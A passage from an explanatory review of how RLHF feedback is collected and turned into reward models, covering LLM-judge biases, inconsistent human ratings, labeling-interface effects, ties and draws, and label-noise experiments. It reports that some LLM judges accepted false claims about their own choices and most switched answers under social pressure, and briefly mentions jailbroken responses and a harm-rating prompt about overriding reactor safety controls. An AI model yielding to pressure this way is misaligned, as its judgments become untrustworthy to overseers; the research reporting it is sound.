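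They also tested pairs in which both answers followed every instruction. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties. In the other comparisons, they chose one answer, often because of its style.

The judges were four open-weight Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and newer judges may be harder to distract. The researchers excluded GPT models, partly because their preferences depended heavily on which answer came first. We also can't learn much from the experiment about how easily people would be distracted.

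Comparisons remove differences in labelers' leniency and make small differences between answers easier to detect, but those small differences may be irrelevant. Comparisons are probably better when labelers can't easily say in advance what a good answer contains, and scores may be better when the instructions set a clear standard. No study has tested this rule directly with human labelers judging AI answers.

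### Answers without an opinion behind them

Neither format helps if the labeler has no opinion to report. Survey researchers call an answer given without a real opinion a non-attitude. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that had little relation to each other. Many seemed to have no stable view and to have answered out of cooperativeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

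Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same thing happens in AI feedback. Besides the small survey on wording described earlier, they analyzed two existing datasets, PRISM (the source of the question about South Africa's president) and PluriHarms (in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were). Both contain ratings on scales of roughly 0 to 100.

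The researchers compared the ratings that the same person gave to near-duplicate items. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Neither percentage measures only inconsistency. In PRISM, the model's reply was identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, so some people may have been rating a better or worse reply. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations came from prompt pairs that the researchers thought deserved different ratings.

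The clearest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the same person rated the same exchange with the same model more than once. One person said "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, because they could see no preference that would explain the difference. They classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

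The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, not of all ratings. The researchers didn't report how many identical exchanges received consistent ratings, and they classified cases as non-attitudes partly by the type of content. The "Hello" ratings might also reflect confusion about the scale, since it isn't obvious what would make a greeting worth 10 or 100.

Comparisons would make this problem harder to see. Someone who has no preference between two greetings can click either one, and either click will look like an ordinary preference. With scores, if the same person rates the exchange twice, a developer might notice that 10 and 100 can't both be right.

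PluriHarms examined seven pairs of similar prompts. Three of the pairs made the same request in different words. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. For the other four pairs, a single researcher decided which prompt was more harmful. In 8% of cases, people rated that prompt at least 15 points lower than the other.

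### Inconsistency and lenient harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues found that random inconsistency changed the average rating, which makes it more of a concern. They divided the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Across raters, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65.

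For this analysis, though, inconsistency didn't mean rating the same item differently. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme ÷ expected variance in random groups of that person's ratings

A person who gives every privacy prompt a 90 gets a ratio of zero on that theme. Someone who gives mild privacy prompts a 20 and serious ones a 90 gets a higher ratio and a lower average, even if they consider every rating carefully. The link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore come partly from people who distinguish more carefully between mild and serious harm.

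The same problem affects the paper's most striking finding, that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half of raters, rather than from all raters, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, while drawing them from only the less consistent half changed it for 11.

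The paper doesn't explain how these counts give 18.6%. They add up to 28, which is 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the published figure may combine them. If so, filtering out the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Some verdicts would also change between any two panels of five simply because the panels contain different people.

The simulation shows that small panels can reach different verdicts depending on who is in them, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Screening people in advance would also be hard, because demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent people were. Repeating some items would test consistency more directly. The researchers suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's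 items, with at least 20 others in between.

### The best of several bad answers

Even consistent comparisons leave out how good the answers are. Suppose a labeler would score four answers to one prompt 7, 6, 5 and 4, and four answers to another prompt 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both rankings produce the same six pairwise preferences, although the best answer to the second prompt is only as good as the worst answer to the first.

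Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, a developer can even add a different number to the scores for each prompt without changing any predictions:

(r(A) + k) − (r(B) + k) = r(A) − r(B)

where k can be 5 for a question about recipes and −5 for a question about drug doses. The comparisons can't show whether the best answer about drug doses is better or worse than the worst recipe. A reward model will still give both answers a score, but it has to guess their relative quality from patterns across many prompts.

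In the peeling example from Bansal and colleagues, the winning story had scored only 2 out of 7. A dataset of comparisons would record it as the chosen answer, just as it would an excellent one. Their method of picking the best of 64 answers has the same limitation, because one answer always wins, even if all 64 are wrong.

A ranking can also make preferences look more orderly than they are. Tripathi and colleagues looked for cycles in comparisons by two Llama 3 judges. In 8% to 11% of the cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C, it did not prefer A to C. A ranking puts the three answers in a single order, so it can't record this conflict.

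The order in which a judge ranks two answers can also depend on the other answers in the list. When the researchers replaced one answer in a list of three, the judges reversed their order for the two unchanged answers in 7% to 17% of cases, and more often when the replaced answer came first. If people do the same, then splitting a ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, produces comparisons that partly depend on answers outside the pair.

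Developers can recover some of the missing information by adding a "both bad" button, or by also collecting scores and using a model that combines them with the comparisons. To check whether winning answers are good, they could have a second group of labelers score a sample of the winners without seeing the losers, because labelers who had just read a worse answer might judge the winner too generously.

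## Layout, order and answer options in labeling interfaces

Developers who collect feedback in the same format can still get different answers if their labeling screens differ. Screens can differ in whether two questions share a page, or whether labelers have a tie button or must pick one response. These details can change the labels and the models that developers train on them.

### Five layouts for the same questions

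In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 917 US labelers to one of five layouts for judging whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Every layout used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets. Each labeler judged up to 50 tweets, and three labelers judged each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
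|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The lowest and highest shares labeled as hate speech differ by 0.32 on the logistic scale. That is about a third of the gap between "forbid" and "allow" in Rugg's poll, even though the wording of the definitions never changed.

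The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Labelers may have ticked only one box because they were in a hurry, or because seeing the two categories together made them treat the categories as alternatives. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. Undecided labelers may also have left boxes empty, since an empty box counted as a "no" on the single screen, while the other layouts required an answer to each question.

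Using these figures to correct for layout would be risky because the effect has not been consistent. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, splitting the questions over two screens lowered the share of offensive-language labels from 40% to about 35%, but in 2023 it raised the share by seven percentage points.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the models trained on the four split layouts made very similar predictions, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.86 to 0.90. The predictions of the model trained on single-screen labels matched theirs less closely, at 0.68 to 0.75. This suggests that the single screen changed the labels systematically, because random errors alone would not have set one model apart so clearly. For hate speech, no layout stood out in this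 way.

Accuracy varied less. On test labels pooled from all five layouts, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases) ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. Models did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others. The reward models of Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, tended to look better when judged in the format they were trained on. None of the five layouts was clearly the best.

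In this experiment, BERT classified tweets and did not serve as a reward model. Later experiments have used simulated labels to test answer options with larger reward models, and human choices in a simple game to test question wording. No published study appears to have randomly assigned labelers to different layouts and trained a modern reward model on each group's answers.

### Order on the screen and order in the session

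The order of the answer options can also affect which one people pick. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. In each, about half the respondents heard two answers in one order and the rest heard them in reverse. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points when it came last. The last answer had a significant advantage in 19% of the experiments, and the first answer did in 2%.

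The researchers attribute the effect to satisficing, in which people look for reasons to accept an option and settle for one that is good enough instead of finding the best. On the telephone, the second option interrupts their thoughts about the first, so the last one gets most of their attention. By the same theory, labelers working on a screen would favor whichever answer they read first. The effect was larger when the questions or answers were harder to understand and when respondents had already answered many questions. Both conditions are common in labeling work, where people compare long answers for hours.

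For two equally good answers, a two-point shift produces a Bradley-Terry gap of only 0.04, and random ordering mostly cancels it out. The shift would matter more if a developer always put the new model's answer on the same side, because the reward model could then treat an effect of position as a difference in quality.

Earlier items in a session can also affect how labelers judge later ones. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found effects in both directions in three datasets. A poor item can make the next one look better by contrast, or it can pull the next score down. In yes-or-no tasks, labelers may also feel that a "no" is due after several "yes" answers.

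*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a labeler who noticed the contrast effect while working. After scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, the labeler felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. Each labeler saw the texts in a different random order, which may explain some of their disagreements. If they had all seen the same order, they might have agreed more, but only because they would have made the same errors.

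Kern and colleagues suspect that boredom and fatigue are also causes, but they did not test for them. In the two layouts where labelers went through all the tweets twice, each category received fewer labels when it came second. Offensive language fell from 59.0% to 54.4%, and hate speech from 33.5% to 31.8%.

If tired labelers only become careless, their errors bring each answer's share of the choices closer to one half. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that strain could also push many labelers in the same direction. For example, if labelers prefer answer A 70% of the time when rested and 40% of the time when exhausted, and they make 30% of their judgments while exhausted, A's share will settle at 61% instead of 70%.

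This is still a hypothesis, though there is a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and less comes from people who compare ordinary answers. Available preference datasets usually leave out how long a labeler had been working and what they had seen before, so outsiders can't easily check the hypothesis.

### What each answer option records

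The available answer options limit what labelers can express. Suppose a user asks how much acetaminophen a healthy adult can take in a day. The usual limit is 4 grams, but answer A gives it as 6 grams and answer B as 10. Both answers are dangerous, and B is worse. The table shows plausible responses from a labeler who considers neither answer acceptable, except in the last row, where the labeler doesn't know the limit.

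| Options on the screen | Labeler's response | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | "A is better" | A over B, as for two good answers |
| A, B or tie | "Tie" | A equal to B, as for two equally good answers |
| Strength of preference | "A is slightly better" | A over B by a small margin |
| A, B, tie or "both bad" | "Both bad" | Both unacceptable, with no order between them |
| Any of these plus "cannot judge" | "Cannot judge" | Nothing about either answer |

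Only the "both bad" option shows that neither answer should reach a user. The standard Bradley-Terry loss can't use this information because it has no zero point. A developer could count "both bad" as two separate rejections and use the threshold model for single answers, which would push both scores down. That would still lose the difference between 6 grams and 10, so the screen would need a follow-up question about which answer is less bad.

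The "cannot judge" option matters most when labelers lack the knowledge to compare the answers. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers have that knowledge, and 48 of those 60 prefer answer A. The other 40 labelers have no basis for a choice.

| How the other 40 respond | A's share | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, half pick each answer | 68% | 0.75 |
| Forced choice, all pick B because it reads better | 48% | −0.08 |
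| "Tie", counted as half a vote for each | 68% | 0.75 |
| "Cannot judge", left out | 80% | 1.39 |

A tie button removes the randomness of guessing, but it shrinks the measured gap between the options as much as guessing does. Forced choices are more harmful if the guesses follow an irrelevant feature, such as style, because such guesses can reverse the ranking.

Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite survey research in which the distribution of answers changed dramatically once people could say "I don't know". But survey respondents sometimes give false answers to finish a questionnaire faster, and labelers could similarly use a "cannot judge" option to skip difficult comparisons. The data would then include fewer judgments of the answers that are hardest to evaluate.

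Meta, like Anthropic, discarded much of the detail from its strength-of-preference scale. Its labelers for Llama 3 could rate an answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta treated the two strongest levels as the same and dropped the rest.

### Training a reward model with ties

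Liu and colleagues propose keeping these weaker judgments. They turn each label into a number z, which is 1 if A is better, 0 if B is better and 0.5 for a tie. "Slightly better" can be 0.75. The loss becomes

loss = −z × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

When z is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When z is 0.5, meaning a tie, the loss is smallest if the two scores are equal, so training pulls them together. When z is 0.75, training pulls the gap between the scores toward log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. Liu and colleagues suggest telling labelers that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer A.

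Finer labels provably make a reward model less prone to fitting noise, provided that the labels average out, whatever scale people use, to the true share of the population that prefers one response to the other. This condition is a form of procedure invariance, and the experiments on wording and layout give reasons to doubt it.

To test the method, the researchers used a large reward model to simulate labels at several levels of detail. They trained two smaller reward models on the labels and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark.

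| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| A, B or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding ties. On new pairs from the training dataset itself, however, results with the most and least detailed labels differed by less than one percentage point.

A second experiment kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. With up to 75% ties, accuracy on RewardBench stayed within about two points of the accuracy without ties and showed no clear trend. Ties had a larger effect on confidence. For the Llama model, a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes fell from 1.04 without ties to 0.33 when a quarter of the pairs were ties. When every pair was a tie, both reward models failed, because giving every answer the same score fits such data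 perfectly.

The simulation was designed so that the averaging condition held, and its ties came from a reward model's scores rather than people's choices. People also choose a tie when they can't judge, don't care or dislike both answers. The results therefore show that ties can help when they mark answers that are about equally good, but not how often people use them that way.

An older alternative, the Rao-Kupper model, gives ties their own probability. With λ as a setting that controls how common ties are,

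P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + λ × e^r(B))

If λ is 2 and the scores are equal, the probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie are each one third. If λ is 1, there are no ties and the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. Liu and colleagues consider the formula with λ unnecessarily complicated for training.

### Draws in arena votes

Draws are common when users compare chatbots. They made up roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in three datasets from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) that Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally capable and move their ratings closer together.

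Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Predictions usually improved when they skipped the updates for draws, even though the results to be predicted still included draws. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1% with Bradley-Terry ratings and 3.0% with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. These gains are relative. On one dataset, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come from using less data.

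The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely for the easiest queries and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. Draws had little connection with how close the two models' ratings were. If two chatbots both correctly name the capital of France, a draw shows that the question was easy but gives little information about which chatbot would do better on a hard one.

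Tang and colleagues put all draws in one category, so their results don't directly show whether users liked both answers or disliked both. If "both bad" were the main reason for draws, the hardest queries should have produced more draws, but they didn't.

These findings are compatible with the benefit of ties in reward-model training. Arena ratings estimate a model's general ability, and a draw on an easy question is poor evidence of that. A reward model scores individual answers, and two correct answers to an easy question should get similar scores. A developer who uses arena votes for both may have good reason to drop draws from the ratings and keep them for training.

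### Changing how people choose

Interfaces can also change what people pay attention to when they compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to do this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; journal version 2026). Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, then compared short clips of a vehicle moving on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50.

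Training algorithms can assume that people compare either the points earned within each clip or the quality of the vehicle's decisions. The second assumption measures quality by regret, the number of points lost by not acting in the best possible way. Suppose a vehicle starts six moves from its destination. In clip 1 it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins. In clip 2 it makes three moves toward the destination.

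| | Points in the clip | Best possible final total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | −1 | 40 | 4 |
| Clip 2 | −3 | 44 | 0 |

The logistic formula predicts that 88% of people will prefer clip 1 if they compare points, but only 2% if they compare regret. An algorithm that makes the wrong assumption about which one people compare would learn that driving away from the destination is good.

In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed either the points or the regret for each clip. Nobody told participants to use these numbers, but their choices moved significantly toward whichever one they saw. In the second experiment, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities, which also changed their choices significantly. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, training on points carried over but training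 on regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people.

The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices toward the points assumption by a small but significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to encourage a third way of comparing clips significantly moved choices toward regret instead, so a developer can't assume that a new wording will have the intended effect.

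For a single chatbot answer, the two assumptions are mostly the same. The difference matters more for AI agents that work through many steps, where a labeler may see only part of the task. An agent that spends an hour writing tests may make less visible progress than one that skips them, but it may have made the better decision.

Beliefs about the system can also affect choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed one group of participants a video of a self-driving car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

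People who had seen the crash favored caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used 46 people per group, out of 259 originally, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. If the videos also changed which answers people felt confident about, keeping only confident answers could account for some of the difference.

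A labeler may be right to take the car's ability into account. A fast route along a cliff suits a car with perfect control but is dangerous for one that sometimes swerves. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a grid with cliffs, using an agent that acted randomly half the time. Training on labels based on the agent's true error rate led to an average score of −7.36 points, compared with −8.45 for labels that assumed perfect control. When the agent acted randomly only 10% of the time, however, assuming perfect control worked better, so accurate beliefs about the agent did not always produce the best training data.

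### Better measurement or manufactured agreement?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people turn their goals into answers, not the goals themselves. They could check the results because they had taught every participant the same scoring rules, but a developer who asks for opinions about chatbot answers has no such rules. If training makes labelers' choices fit a formula better, those choices have become more predictable, but the resulting scores may be no more accurate.

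In the game, too, choices that fit a formula better didn't always yield more accurate rewards. Training people to compare points made their choices fit the points formula much better, yet rewards learned from those choices led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the formula, which can't always identify the correct rewards from people's choices. When they trained people on regret and tested them on a new game, choices fit the regret formula no better than the control group's did, but the learned rewards led to good play more often.

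Agreement between labelers is no better as evidence of accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. If a developer trains them all to read it as informative, they will agree more often, and each will probably be more consistent. That is an improvement if the developer wants to measure how informative the answers are, but if the labels are meant to represent what the public finds helpful, the training hides a real difference of opinion. Repeating questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because labelers can consistently judge the wrong quality.

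Steering is therefore easiest to defend when labelers are applying a standard the developer has openly set, or when it corrects a false belief. Dandekar and colleagues make a similar distinction for videos of an agent. Showing labelers a representative sample of its behavior gives them accurate information, whereas hiding its failures to get more favorable labels is manipulation.

Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of steering took place. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. Like pollsters, developers select people, ask them questions and combine the answers, but the developers' instructions also help determine what the finished system may output. Kreuter also worked on the hate-speech experiment, and Booth on the delivery game.

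D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward. They conclude that current RLHF practice falls short of survey standards in defining whom the labelers represent, establishing what the questions measure, and combining and interpreting the answers. They also find that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well deployed systems reflect different people's values. They reviewed only OpenAI's documents, so the review can't show whether other developers disclose more.

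Readers can't tell from published labels alone which answer options the labelers had. A dataset without ties, for example, could come from labelers who had no tie button or from a developer who deleted the ties before release.

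## What biased judgments do to a reward model

A reward model gives each answer a single score, with no record of who judged it or what question they were asked. Some biases cancel out when a developer fits the scores, but others remain, and training a language model on the scores can make them much larger.

### Which biases cancel

Leniency cancels out in a comparison because the same person judges both answers, just as it does between two scores from a single labeler. Comparisons therefore produce the same Bradley-Terry gap whether the labelers are lenient or strict.

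Pooled scores are less safe because a strict labeler may judge one answer and a lenient labeler the other. If answers are assigned to labelers at random, this adds only random error, which shrinks as more scores are collected. Otherwise it is a bias. Suppose chatbot A's answers deserve a 5 and chatbot B's a 4, but lenient labelers add a point and strict ones subtract one. If lenient labelers judge 20% of A's answers and 80% of B's, and strict labelers judge the rest, A averages 4.4 and B averages 4.6.

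Pooling approvals from labelers with different thresholds can make a reward model underestimate the quality gap between answers, even when answers are assigned to labelers at random. Suppose answer A has a quality of 1 and answer B a quality of 0, and that half the labelers have an approval threshold of 2 and the other half a threshold of −2. In the threshold model, the strict half approves A 27% of the time and the lenient half 95%, which averages to 61%. B averages 50%. The fitted gap is log(61/39), or 0.45, instead of 1, and collecting more approval judgments won't widen it.

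| Bias | Comparisons | Pooled scores | Pooled approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant leniency | Cancels | Averages out only if chance assigns the answers | Shrinks the gap, and can reverse the order if lenient labelers judge more of one kind of answer |
| Random slips | Shrink the gap | Average out | Shrink the gap |
| A question that changes the weight of good and bad features | Can reverse the order | Can reverse the order | Can reverse the order |

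The evidence is mixed on whether ratings or comparisons train the better reward model. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018), a mathematical analysis of reviewers' ratings, proves that some methods using raw scores outperform any method that uses only their order, even when each reviewer's scale is arbitrary and unknown. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people both rated and compared the same answers. Reward models trained on the ratings outperformed those trained on the comparisons by a large margin. However, the comparison data left out pairs that labelers couldn't tell apart, and the two sets of models were trained with different loss functions. Earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters had found that the two formats produced similarly accurate reward models.

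### Mixing "better" and "worse"

Leniency affects both answers equally, so it cancels out when they are compared. A question that changes how people weigh good and bad features affects the two answers differently, so its effect stays in the fitted scores.

In the earlier example of compatibility, people both chose and rejected an enriched option 69% of the time, so counting each rejection as a choice of the other option and mixing the two questions equally gave a fitted gap of zero. Other mixtures give other gaps:

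| Labels from "Which is better?" | Labels from "Which is worse?" | Enriched answer's share | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 20% | 61% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 39% | −0.46 |
| 0% | 100% | 31% | −0.80 |

The reward model's ranking depends on how many questions of each type the developer asked. If rejecting were only noisier than choosing, the ranking would be the same for any mix of the two.

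A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. Labelers may see no difference between the answers, they may be split into two opposing camps, they may be clicking at random, or two questions may have canceled each other out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* makes the related point that standard models of noisy choice don't distinguish people with no preference from people with a real preference that changes with the context.

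Developers may also ask raters different questions depending on the topic, as Anthropic did when it asked for the more harmful answer only in red-teaming conversations. A reward model could then learn to associate each question's effect with the topics it was used for. It might favor enriched answers to ordinary prompts and bland answers to sensitive ones, and the preference for bland answers would look like deliberate caution.

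Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". Their examples include the labeler's identity and whether the labeler is judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The wording of the question also fits the definition. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly paired answers, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

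As a result, the order of two answers can depend on a third. In the compatibility example, the enriched answer (3 units of good, 3 of bad) and the bland one (1 of each) tie when the developer asks both questions equally often. The table shows what happens when the developer adds a third answer.

| Third answer | Enriched answer's average win rate | Bland answer's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (0 good, 1 bad) | 59.5% | 61.5% |
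| Good (2 good, 0 bad) | 32.2% | 31.0% |

The bland answer ranks above the enriched one when the third answer is poor and below it when the third answer is good, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The differences here are small. Fitting scores directly by least squares would avoid this because it gives each answer its average value whatever else is in the dataset, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show.

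They also trained on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. The ranges showed where the two objectives conflicted. Penalizing answers with wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to prefer jailbroken responses, which a chatbot gives after a user tricks it into ignoring its safety training. This is evidence from real AI feedback that mixing questions affects the reward model, but the questions were about two different qualities, not the same quality asked about in two ways.

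The most direct evidence on the effect of wording alone comes from the delivery game used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. They worded the question to suit one assumption about how people compare clips, then learned rewards from the answers under that assumption. These rewards led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from a neutral question. The game was simple and few people took part, so the result shows that wording can affect a learned reward but is weak evidence of how much it would affect a chatbot's.

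### Swapped choices

People often fail to notice when someone secretly replaces their choice with the option they turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, participants chose between faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with AI answers. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's data. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had not picked, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, or at least unmentioned (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%).

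Some people defended an answer they hadn't picked. One participant had picked an answer that said Lucifer is called the morning star because of a link to Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". But only 21% of justifications were based on the answer the person hadn't picked. Another 34.5% described the one they had picked, and 35.5% were too vague to tell. Nine participants described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward, although they hadn't objected to any at the time.

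Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen, so the choices were genuine, and an ordinary labeling platform would have recorded them correctly. The experiment shows that people monitor their own choices poorly, but not that 91% of real labels, or any other share, are wrong.

Asking the same people again is a more direct test of whether labels are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". These figures would mean slips in about 15% and 29% of judgments, assuming that every judgment within each group had the same independent chance of being a slip and that nobody switched to a tie. The estimates are imprecise because there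 were only ten participants.

### Flipped labels

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, by flipping a random share of the labels on Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. The two reward models were DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). On 8,552 test pairs with their original labels, Wu measured accuracy (how often the preferred answer scored higher) and margin (how much higher it scored on average).

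The margin fell by half when, for DeBERTa, 16.3% of labels were wrong and, for Gemma, 32.6% were. Accuracy hardly changed at first. The table compares the measured loss of accuracy with what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a pair on which 80% of labelers agree.

| Labels flipped | Share for the preferred answer | Bradley-Terry gap | Measured fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | – |
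| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Like random clicks, random flips shrink the gap but keep the order, and accuracy depends only on the order. By the same formula, a perfectly fitted model would lose half its margin when 25% of labels were flipped, or fewer. Gemma's figure is probably higher because of how Wu trained it, or because Wu fitted the curve to only five levels of corruption. The flips also added to any errors already in the original labels.

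Real reward models learn from a limited number of pairs, and flipping labels changes some of their rankings. With 30% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 20% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Its scores also followed length more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.29. If flipping labels only shrank all the score gaps in proportion, a developer could make up for it by lowering β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but lowering β doesn't correct changed rankings.

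Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The version trained on the original labels served as the judge, so it was bound to favor its own picks, which scored 0.335 higher than random answers. This gain shrank as corruption increased, reaching about zero when half the labels were wrong, as expected, because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information in them. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought that selection was working.

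Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in two other ways, reversing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the clearest pairs left the margin largely intact, but reversing the closest ones nearly eliminated it, and DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently. This is worrying because labelers are probably least consistent on close pairs. But Wu reversed every pair in each group, while an unsure labeler gets some of them right.

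Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't necessarily help. Wu told fifteen language models that they had picked the answer they had turned down. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some relied on their own written reasoning to catch it. When Wu had the models give only their choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Social pressure was far more effective than misinformation. When Wu said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. These were older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

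### Scoring the best and worst words

An asymmetry between endorsing and rejecting might be visible in finished reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and fragments of text that language models process, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

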